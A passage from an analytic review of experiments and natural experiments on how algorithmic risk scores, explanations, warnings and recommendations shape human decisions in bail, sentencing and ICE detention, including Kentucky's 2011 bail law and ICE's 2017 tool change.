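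In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians gave their plans before they saw an AI's advice, which provides a benchmark for measuring the advice's effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But people who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it, so asking for one first could understate a tool's influence.

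A comparison group without advice avoids that problem, but it shows only the average effect, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed with and without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions significantly influenced the doses. But the doctors' reports of how useful they found the AI's explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so asking people what influenced them is a poor substitute for either method.

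A tool can affect decision-makers without changing their decisions. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that people become more confident, perhaps wrongly, when a recommendation matches their own judgment. A judge who has decided to detain a man, for example, might stop listening for reasons to release him once the tool recommends detention.

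## Experiments that add explanations, ranges, defaults or warnings

Besides an estimate and a recommendation, a report to a judge can give a range around the estimate, list the facts that raised it, or warn about the tool's flaws. The form can also ask for the judge's own estimate before showing the tool's, or have the tool's answer already filled in. Designers hope these additions will help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, so higher agreement with the tool isn't enough to show that they work.

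### Ranges

A figure such as 30% can look more certain than it is. It comes from a limited number of past cases and may be the average for a broad category. Rodriguez tested whether court actors would decide differently if they saw a range. Each of her 298 participants read about a defendant accused of a violent or nonviolent offense and saw a risk level with a probability of 30%, 40%, 50% or 30–50% beside it.

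The range had no significant effect, and this did not vary with the type of offense. Under the decision rule described earlier, a judge should treat "30–50%" and "40%" alike if she considers every value in the range equally likely, because her expected losses depend only on the average. A range could still help a judge who has information about the defendant that the tool lacks, since a wide range is a reason to give the tool less weight, but a short written case provides little such information.

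Rodriguez reports that the risk information had no significant effect on decisions, although the single figures should have mattered more, because 50% is well above 30%. When participants explained their choices, they often mentioned the defendant's risk but seldom the figure. If they weren't using the figure, a range around it would be of little use to them.

About 75 people read each version. If half of them would release the defendant, a comparison of two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more, and Rodriguez acknowledges that the study may have missed small effects. The largest group of participants was defense attorneys, whose job is to argue for release whatever the risk estimate.

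### Estimating the risk before seeing the tool's number

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of presenting the same prediction. The participants were members of the public recruited online. In one part of the study, 1,156 people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. In the other, 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases with known outcomes and earned more for accurate estimates. The task was therefore close to what a risk tool does, but nobody had to decide whether to detain a defendant.

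Green and Chen scored each estimate with the formula

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person failed and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant causes no trouble and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if he is arrested. The last two columns of the table give the share of the gap between unaided people and the tool that each presentation closed.

| What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Gap closed, defendants | Gap closed, loans |
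|---|---|---|---|
| Case description only | 0.750 | 0% | 0% |
| Description and the tool's number | 0.774 | 46% | 68% |
| Description, then the number after a first estimate | 0.782 | 60% | 82% |
| Description and number, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 1% | 33% |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 100% | 100% |

People who made their own estimate first did slightly better than those who saw the algorithm's estimate straight away. The difference was significant in both settings (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019), although neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

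Much of the improvement seems to have come from practice. These participants' first estimates for each defendant, made before they saw the tool's number, already averaged 0.772, which accounts for about two-thirds of their total gain over people who never saw the tool. They had apparently learned what a realistic risk looks like from the tool's numbers for earlier defendants.

Estimating first also narrowed a racial gap. When the tool's number was higher than unaided participants' average estimate, people who saw it straight away moved 50% of the way toward it for Black defendants but only 12% for white defendants. This gap of 38 percentage points shrank to 7 among people who estimated first. The measurement could explain part of the difference, because Green and Chen used each person's own first estimate as the starting point for this group and other people's average for the rest. But a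 second measure without that problem also showed a smaller gap. The racial difference in how far final estimates were above or below the tool's was 2.3 points among people who saw the number straight away and 0.6 among those who estimated first.

The usual argument for asking people for their own prediction first is that it prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this with 531 online participants, who estimated the chance that people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. For 25 cases, about half saw the tool's estimate at once. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

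People who answered before seeing the tool's number gave final estimates that were 13.3 points from it on average, compared with 16.1 points for those who saw it at once. Anchoring would lead us to expect the opposite. Perhaps people took being asked a second time, with the tool's number as the only new information, as an invitation to revise. The result also eases the worry that people who have committed to an answer will refuse to change it.

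The extra uptake didn't improve accuracy. Both groups got between 57% and 58% of their yes-or-no predictions right, so Green and Chen's small gain in accuracy doesn't look robust. Fogliato and colleagues also found no racial difference in uptake.

Large changes in people's estimates had little effect on their yes-or-no answers. Participants who answered before seeing the tool's estimate then moved their own estimates 37% of the way toward it on average, but they changed only 10% of their yes-or-no predictions, and agreement with the tool's implied answers rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. Many hadn't been using a consistent cut-off to begin with. They predicted a rearrest in 26% of cases where they had put its probability below 50%, even though this cost them money on average.

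Real sentences are even further from these predictions. In the same Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanors, although the two groups had similar rearrest rates (47% and 45%). A judge who sentences mainly by the seriousness of the crime could adopt a better risk estimate and still impose the same sentence. The participants also worked fast, taking a median of ten seconds per assessment.

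### Showing the number only when it might help

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, discussed earlier for its analysis of Green and Chen's data, also reports a new experiment with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. The researchers trained a model on past participants' estimates to predict when the tool would be more accurate than the person. After a participant made a first estimate, the model's prediction determined whether they saw the tool's estimate.

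| When participants saw the tool's number | Average score | Share of the distance moved toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 32% |
| In 37% of cases, chosen by the model | 0.781 | 81% |
| About as often, chosen at random | 0.755 | 77% |

People gave the number far more weight when it appeared only some of the time, even if it appeared at random. The increase therefore doesn't show that they had become better at recognizing good advice, which the model identified for them.

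The higher average also came with a trade-off. With the model's selection, participants wrongly predicted trouble for 23% of the defendants who caused none, down from 38% when they always saw the number. But they missed 51% of those who did cause trouble, up from 42%. A court that considers mistaken releases much worse than mistaken detentions might not want this change.

### Pre-filled answers and feedback

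Green and Chen gave another group a form on which the tool's estimate was already selected. This default did not significantly change accuracy compared with showing the number alone. They tested it because some courts treat the tool's result as the presumptive answer and require judges to justify an override. In the experiment, however, participants could override it by clicking another number, without giving a reason or answering to anyone. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the pressure to follow advice comes from what decision-makers stand to lose by departing from it, and these participants stood to lose almost nothing. The result therefore provides little evidence about a default that a judge can reject only in writing.

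Telling participants the true outcome after each case was worse than not telling them. In the pretrial setting, this feedback removed nearly all of the tool's benefit. Participants matched the tool's number in 43% of first cases but only 26% of later ones, and many switched to estimates of 0% or 100%.

They seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from outcomes that are always yes or no. If a group of defendants has a true risk of 30%, an estimate of 30% looks wrong every time, yet it earns an average score of

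0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

An estimate of 0% looks exactly right for seven in ten defendants, but its average score is only 0.70. Training judges by telling them how individual cases turned out could have the same effect, while showing them a table of outcomes for a hundred similar defendants might avoid it.

### A Catalan tool with lay and professional users

Researchers in Catalonia tested RisCanvi, a tool that the region's justice department uses to assess prisoners. They recruited 541 people online and 68 students and professionals in data science, criminology and prison work. Unlike the experiments on order and defaults described above, this one included people who assess risk for a living. Participants read 23 facts about each of 11 partly invented prisoners and estimated the risk of a new violent offense. Most then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of the tool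 and could revise their answer.

Revised answers were generally more accurate, but the interface made little difference. In the first round, participants rated the reoffender in a random pair as higher risk 62% of the time when the tool showed only a category and 61% when it also showed a probability. In the second round, they did so 67% of the time with a category and a probability and 62% with a category and a scale that ranked the prisoner against others, but this difference was not significant.

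Participants with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their estimates, while online participants revised 26% and data scientists 13%. Experience with prisoners evidently didn't make people less willing to use the tool's predictions. But each specialist group had fewer than 30 members, and prison staff may have revised more because they already knew and trusted RisCanvi.

### Explaining a risk score

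Green and Chen showed another group the tool's number with a list of the facts that had noticeably raised or lowered it. Such a list might stop people from counting a fact twice, for example by adding ten points for a missed court date already included in the number. The list didn't improve accuracy. Similarly, one-sentence explanations didn't significantly raise Dutch police officers' trust.

The explanations apparently still helped people distinguish good loan predictions from bad ones, because participants gave more weight to the tool where its predictions turned out better. For defendants, participants gave it more weight where its predictions turned out worse. This test is harsh because it compares each estimate with a single yes-or-no outcome.

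A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if one fact were different. For the hypothetical man awaiting trial, the explanation might be that his new-arrest score would fall from 4 to 3 if he had not missed a court date. Such explanations are meant to show how sensitive the tool is to a single fact. If one old missed hearing separates "release" from "electronic monitoring", a judge may want to know why he missed it.

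When Yacoby and colleagues added counterfactual explanations to PSA reports, the eight judges first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts and then ignored them. The judges already used the PSA in their own courts, and each worked through about four invented cases while thinking aloud. After the first four judges misread the explanations, the researchers gave the other four a live lesson with examples of how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then correctly explain what a counterfactual was, but they still made the same mistake when they worked through a case.

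That mistake could be serious in court. One explanation mentioned a hypothetical pending charge, and a judge wanted to know what the charge was. Yacoby and colleagues point out that detaining someone because of a conviction that existed only in an explanation would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

One judge did see a use for the explanations. If one small change made the recommendation jump sharply, this judge would question the tool's arithmetic and might ask about the circumstances of a missed hearing. But the judge also worried that such a jump might mean the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". A jump like that suggests the tool is unstable, which is a reason to trust it less but doesn't by itself support stricter conditions.

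### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which may be easier to follow than a list of factors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested such explanations on Israeli university students who had to choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, as in some intelligence tests.

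In a first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation, but not after they saw the answer alone.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups. Each student attempted ten puzzles, and four of the groups had help from an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. They counted a "recovery" when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. Students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer recovered in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for those who got a written explanation.

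With 20 students per group and four mistakes per student, that is 30 recoveries out of 80 against 13 out of 80. The differences in recovery across the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also faced different mistakes, because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the explanations and a program built for such puzzles produced the probabilities.

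Accuracy differed much less than recovery. Students who saw probabilities followed correct answers less often, 75.8% of the time compared with 84.2% for those who read explanations. Over ten puzzles, the two groups' expected numbers of correct answers were

probabilities: 6 × 0.758 + 4 × 0.375 ≈ 6.0
explanations: 6 × 0.842 + 4 × 0.162 ≈ 5.7.

Better recovery was partly offset by more rejections of good advice, and the accuracy of the four groups with AI help didn't differ significantly.

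In a third experiment, with 80 students and logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), the order reversed, and explanations led to more correct answers than probabilities. Students who read a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 60% for the AI alone. They recovered from more of the AI's errors (47.5% against 35.0%), but most of their advantage came from following its correct answers more often (89% against 55%). Probabilities were a poor guide because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

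The LSAT result is the best evidence here that explanations can help, but it may not extend to risk estimates. A student can check whether a written argument about a logic question holds, but no argument can establish whether a particular defendant will be arrested. An explanation of the defendant's score can reveal a factual error, such as someone else's conviction on his record, but otherwise it gives the judge little to check. Also, the probability shown with a logic question is the AI's confidence in its answer, whereas the answer a risk tool gives is itself a probability.

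*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to risk assessment. The 320 online participants read tables of facts about real people and predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a yes-or-no prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

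No style of explanation significantly changed accuracy, but explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The most persuasive versions may also have made it harder to tell the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes, although this comes from an exploratory analysis. Like people judging a defendant from a record, participants had a few facts about a person and couldn't verify the prediction by reasoning. Their decisions differed from those about defendants, though, because a wrong guess about a student's grade harmed nobody and participants learned the right answer straight after each case.

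Marusich and colleagues also cite their earlier research, in which people made better decisions when a prediction came with information about its uncertainty. Together with the pattern puzzles, this gives some support to showing how uncertain a prediction is rather than explaining the reasons for it. A court that reports "30%" instead of only "release" already does this, in a sense.

### Warnings about the tool

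In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. But it required a written notice of the tool's limitations in the presentence report. Judges must be told that the developer keeps the weights secret, that scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developer hadn't designed it for sentencing.

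These cautions give a judge reasons to doubt risk scores but no way to act on that doubt in a particular case. If a defendant's reported risk is 30%, the judge can't work out from a warning about secret weights whether the right figure is 20% or 40%. The caution about group data applies equally to every score, so it can't help her decide which ones to set aside.

Green and Chen argue that the court, in expecting judges to use their discretion, assumed an ability that people may not have. At the end of their experiment, they asked participants how accurate the tool had been. None of the ten groups gave ratings that reliably tracked the tool's accuracy on the cases each person had seen, and people in three groups rated it higher when it had done worse. Most participants never learned the outcomes, so they had little way to judge, but those who learned the outcome of every case did no better.

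Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the Wisconsin cautions. American laypeople with jury experience saw a tool's predictions and made bail decisions in past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed their estimates of the risk and their confidence, but did not change whether they granted bail or make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Neither plainer language nor telling people that the tool's accuracy was low made a real difference. This suggests that the proposal to print "correct approximately 1 in 9 times" beside a high-risk flag may not change decisions either, although a figure for one specific flag is more useful than a general statement about accuracy. Trained judges might also respond differently, especially if a lawyer uses the warning to challenge the score.

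Marusich and colleagues describe research by Bo and colleagues (2025) in which warnings worked better. Persistent disclaimers tended to help people rely more appropriately on a language model's answers. The research used LSAT questions, so participants who took the warning seriously could work out the answers themselves. A judge who doubts a 30% risk estimate can't check it this way, because the outcome isn't known until after she has decided.

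## Bail judges and immigration officers when recommendations were added or removed

Court decisions have real consequences, whereas people in an experiment know that their answers won't send anyone to jail. But many courts start giving judges predictions and recommendations at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which had an effect. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its judges already had access to each defendant's risk category when a law that took effect in June 2011 added a recommendation for some categories and not others. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) treats this as a natural experiment, a change that affects some cases and not others for reasons outside the researcher's control.

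### What changed in Kentucky

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer called a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk category, which came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. The answers produced a score from 0 to 24, with 0–5 classed as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges heard the category but not the score.

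The hypothetical man awaiting trial would get seven points for his pending case, two for his misdemeanor conviction and two for the missed court date. His total of 11 would make him moderate risk. If the officer couldn't verify that he had lived in the area for a year, he would have 13 points and still be moderate risk. If he also had no verified means of support, he would get one more point and be high risk.

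The new law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money (Albright calls this "lenient bail"). It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to apply only to scores below 4, not 14.

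### Comparing defendants before and after the law

Albright estimated the recommendation's effect using a method called differences-in-differences. She took the change in bail decisions after June 2011 among low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracted the change among high-risk defendants, whose cases still came with no recommendation. This helps separate the recommendation's effect from anything else that made judges more lenient that summer. For example, if lenient bail rose by 20 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants and by 5 among high-risk defendants, the estimated effect would be 15 points.

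The data cover more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when Kentucky used the same scoring rules. Albright left out offenses for which the law also directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that provision would have changed the mix of defendants judges saw.

The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of roughly 50%, and it rose at every score from 0 to 13. But judges still required money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

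The method assumes that, without the recommendation, the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel. They did so before the law, but Albright has less than three months of data from that period.

### Comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off

Albright's other method, differences-in-discontinuities, focuses on defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points should have almost the same risk, so if judges treat them very differently, the reason is probably something other than risk. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.

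The risk label judges hear also changes at the cut-off, between "moderate" and "high", and the share of defendants with a past felony conviction rises from about 40% just below it to 60% just above it. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

This is an increase of about 40%, because only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail. In percentage points, the effect is less than half the average of 15 for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The two effects look similar as percentage increases only because judges were already so strict with defendants near the cut-off.

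### How much of the effect came from the recommendation

The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional. If some judges heard the category for the first time after June 2011, part of the increase in lenient bail could be due to the prediction instead of the recommendation. Both the 50% and the 40% are therefore upper bounds on the recommendation's effect.

Court records don't show what officers and judges discussed on the phone, so Albright had to estimate how often they had used the categories. She did this by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off between low and moderate risk. The label changes at that cut-off but the recommendation doesn't, because neither category had a recommendation before the law and both had the same one afterward. If the two groups are otherwise similar, any gap in how often they got lenient bail is due to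 the label.

| Cut-off | Category changes? | Recommendation changes? | Gap in lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low–moderate, before the law | Yes | No | 7.9 points |
| Low–moderate, after the law | Yes | No | 9.9 points |
| Moderate–high, before the law | Yes | No | 6.5 points |
| Moderate–high, after the law | Yes | Yes | 12.7 points |

If every judge used the categories after the law and the gap was then 9.9 points, the 7.9-point gap before the law suggests that judges were already using the categories in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 0.80).

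Albright then worked out how much of the 6.2-point effect the risk labels could explain. Before the law, labelling a defendant "moderate" instead of "high" accounted for at most the whole 6.5-point gap. Judges used the labels in only 80% of cases, so the label's full effect was at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 8.1 points. The law extended the labels to the remaining 20% of cases, which adds at most 0.20 × 8.1 ≈ 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for defendants near the cut-off.

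The 80% estimate is uncertain because it depends on the short period before the law. If the true figure were 60%, the same calculation would put the recommendation's effect at 1.9 points or more, and at 51% the lower bound would be zero. Albright's conclusion that the recommendation had some effect of its own would therefore hold even if the estimate were fairly far off, but the size of the effect is less certain.

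As a second check, Albright looked at misdemeanor cases with zero points, which made up 7% of the data. These defendants had no past convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge could tell within moments that they were low risk, so the label "low" should have added almost no information. Yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is good evidence that the law did more than inform judges about risk.

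The Kentucky evidence is weaker for recommendations in general, because Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature and a judge who rejected it had to give a reason. In Green and Chen's experiment, giving participants a pre-filled estimate that they could change with a click had no significant effect on accuracy. A recommendation that a software company prints on a form might have less influence than one in a statute.

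### What the label did on its own

At the low–moderate cut-off, judges were 9.9 points more likely to set lenient bail for defendants just inside "low" than for those just inside "moderate", although both groups had the same recommendation. The label's apparent effect there is larger than the recommendation's effect at the other cut-off. Mock jurors also responded strongly to category labels, but these were judges making real decisions.

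Some of the gap could reflect differences between the defendants. For example, a pending case adds seven points, so nobody with a score of 6 or less has one, while many people with slightly higher scores do. But the rate of lenient bail was about the same for all scores from 6 to 13, which suggests that pending cases did not cause the gap.

That flat rate also shows that grouping scores into broad levels can hide differences in risk. A defendant with 6 points and one with 13 have quite different records, and the state's formula rated the second as much riskier, but judges who heard "moderate" for both treated them much the same. Albright suggests that once a defendant has several risk factors, a judge on a short call can't easily tell a low moderate score from a high one.

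### From bail decisions to actual release

Dropping a bail requirement doesn't necessarily change whether a defendant is released, because some defendants would have paid. The Intercept (2020) reports a 13-percentage-point increase in the share of people released without having to post bail in the months after Kentucky's law. But in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that the overall release rate rose by only 4 points. The rate would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

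These figures are compatible with Albright's. The recommendation had a large effect on the kind of bail judges set and a much smaller effect on who stayed in jail. Its effect fell far short of what the legislature had asked for. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tool.

### Overrides for Black and white defendants

In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) estimated the recommendation's effect separately by race. Before the law, judges set lenient bail for about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants at low or moderate risk. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. These figures imply that judges overrode the recommendation for roughly half of the white defendants and three in five of the Black defendants.

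Albright calculates that if judges had never overridden the recommendation, there would still have been a racial gap of 3.3 percentage points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from overrides.

Individual judges may have treated Black and white defendants differently, or judges with more Black defendants may have been less responsive to the recommendation for all their defendants. Albright's evidence mostly supports the second explanation. When she allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

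A statewide racial gap can therefore grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Over half of Kentucky's counties have fewer than 5% Black defendants, while a few have more than 30%. If judges in those few counties override the recommendation more often than judges elsewhere, Black defendants statewide will benefit less from it than white defendants. So a court can't assess a recommendation's racial effects by checking the tool alone.

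Why those judges responded less is unclear. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in places with more racial diversity. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural, so the difference might depend more on whether a county is urban than on race.

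### Do recommendations protect judges from blame?

Judges had already heard the risk category in most cases, so Albright attributes the recommendation's effect to a change in their incentives, as in the model described earlier. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge who releases someone against public opinion can lose the next election. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

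She also cites judges in New York City who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In her Milwaukee example, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics said, among other things, that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data show that something other than the prediction affected judges' decisions, but they don't establish that it was blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought it was their duty to respect the legislature's wishes. Having to give a reason also made setting money bail slightly more work, which might matter on a call that lasts a few minutes.

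The recommendation could also have changed judges' beliefs about risk. Nobody had told them what percentage "moderate" stood for, so a judge who learned that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants released might have concluded that these defendants were safer than she had thought. This explanation is weak for misdemeanor defendants with zero points, because judges already knew they were low risk.

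The pattern across scores doesn't settle the question either. If a recommendation only somewhat reduces the downside of release for a judge, it should matter most for defendants the judge was undecided about. In Kentucky, lenient bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Judges' thresholds could have varied widely, which is plausible because they had required money from about 40% of defendants with a score of 0. But some judges could also have followed the law's recommendation regardless of the risk.

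In the current abstract, Albright claims more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". This claim covers effort and duty as well as blame, and the evidence supports it better than a claim about blame alone.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tests whether judges follow recommendations more closely when the public is watching, using bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterward. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

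We would expect this timing if judges fear blame for releasing someone against advice. But judges who become harsher before elections would also detain more high-risk people, even without a recommendation. The two explanations differ most for defendants whom the tool recommends releasing. If a recommendation protects judges from blame, they should follow it at least as often before an election, whereas judges who are just becoming harsher should override it more often.

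### When the immigration agency's tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people it is trying to deport. Its Risk Classification Assessment rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, then recommends what to do. An officer decides, and a supervisor can overrule the officer.

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the options its risk assessment tool could recommend, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compares decisions made just before and after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

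This comparison can rule out gradual trends, such as a slow hardening of attitudes after the change of president in January 2017, but it can't separate the effects of changes made on the same day. Along with the release recommendation, ICE changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman acknowledges that he can't tell how much of the effect came from the scores rather than the recommendations. The Kentucky study is more informative about recommendations alone, because the scoring there stayed the same.

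The tool was now recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. If officers had been judging each case on its merits, they should have overridden recommendations to detain much more often, but the override rate rose only slightly. Supervisors offset part of this rise because they became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

ICE officers have less freedom than judges. A judge may face criticism for ignoring a recommendation, but an ICE officer must answer to the agency that changed the tool. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through software, and officers could reasonably have read the removal of "release" as an instruction from above. The fall in releases may therefore reflect obedience to an employer more than trust in an algorithm.

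### A closer look at New York

The agency's policy looks even more important in figures from ICE's New York office. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a statement filed in a federal lawsuit, analyzed about 20,400 decisions from 2013 to 2019. This table covers people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk, and it omits 2017, when the tool changed partway through the year.

| Year | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | ICE released them | ICE detained them without bond |
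|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 54% | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 23% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% | 58% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

Hausman told the court that the changes in the tool's recommendations had triggered the rise in detention. That is consistent with the fall in the release rate from 42% in 2016 to 3% in 2018, but not with the fall from 54% to 23% between 2014 and 2015, when the tool was recommending release almost as often as before. ICE removed the option of detention with the chance of release on bond in February 2015, but the tool had never recommended bond for people rated low on both risks, so this can't directly explain why ICE released fewer of them. Something else, perhaps agency priorities or the kinds of people ICE was arresting, had an effect almost as large as the later change to the tool.

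In the 2018 figures, the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond, including at least 139 whom the tool had not recommended for detention. Supervisors may have been less willing to release people without a "release" recommendation, or they may have been applying the policy that led ICE to remove that recommendation.

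### Tools that adapt to their users

Officers can also agree with a tool often because the agency has changed it to suit them. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when officers had to enter an explanation each time they disagreed with the tool. Officers objected more often when it rated someone low risk than when it rated someone high risk. ICE went through 19 versions of the tool in those years, adding, removing and reweighting risk factors, partly to reduce these objections.

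Officers also disagreed with the tool more often as the 2016 presidential election approached, although neither the tool nor the presentation of its estimates had changed. The rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%. Koulish and Calvo link this to politics, since the officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump. A court or agency that compares override rates before and after a redesign could therefore easily mistake a political shift for an effect of the new format.

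### Overrides in other settings

Judges have overridden the harsher recommendation far more often than ICE officers did, but the officers overrode recommendations to release more often than bail judges did. Hausman compares his results with two studies of judges:

| Decision-makers | Overrode the more lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsher recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | 12% of "release" | More than half of "detain" |
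| Virginia sentencing judges | 57% of recommendations for diversion | 27% of recommendations against diversion |
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half of "release" | Almost none of "detain" |

The bail judges mostly overrode the tool to release people, while the ICE officers did so to detain them. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, a sentence that keeps someone out of prison or jail. These patterns depend on how much people trust each tool and on where its designers set the cut-off. If a tool recommends detention only for extremely dangerous people, decision-makers will probably seldom override that advice.

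Override rates also exaggerate a recommendation's influence, because people often agree with advice that matches what they would have decided anyway. Virginia's judges diverted 43% of the people the tool recommended for diversion and 27% of the others. The difference is 16 percentage points, but the people it recommended were lower risk, so judges would presumably have diverted them more often than the others even without the recommendation.

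### What changes at other cut-offs

Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off avoids this problem, but how to interpret the result depends on what the decision-maker sees change at that cut-off. Bo Cowgill's 2018 study of COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*, looked at points on the scale where the risk label changes. Albright cites it as evidence that a change of label affects outcomes in criminal cases. The label carries no recommendation, so the study is most comparable to Kentucky's low–moderate cut-off.

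In Virginia, the recommendation and the risk category change at the same cut-off, so a sentencing judge who reads that someone is suitable for diversion also learns that the person's score is in the lower-risk group. Researchers therefore can't tell from a jump in diversion at that point whether judges are responding to the advice or to the classification. More broadly, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, even though the tool recommended less incarceration for many defendants.

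Errors in calculating recommendations provide another natural experiment. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a punishment based on the offense and the person's record. When someone miscalculated the recommendation, sentences moved in the direction of the error, even though the facts of the case were the same. But a judge who didn't notice the error may have taken the recommendation as correct information about how serious the case was, so the result doesn't show whether the recommendation changed judges' beliefs or their incentives.

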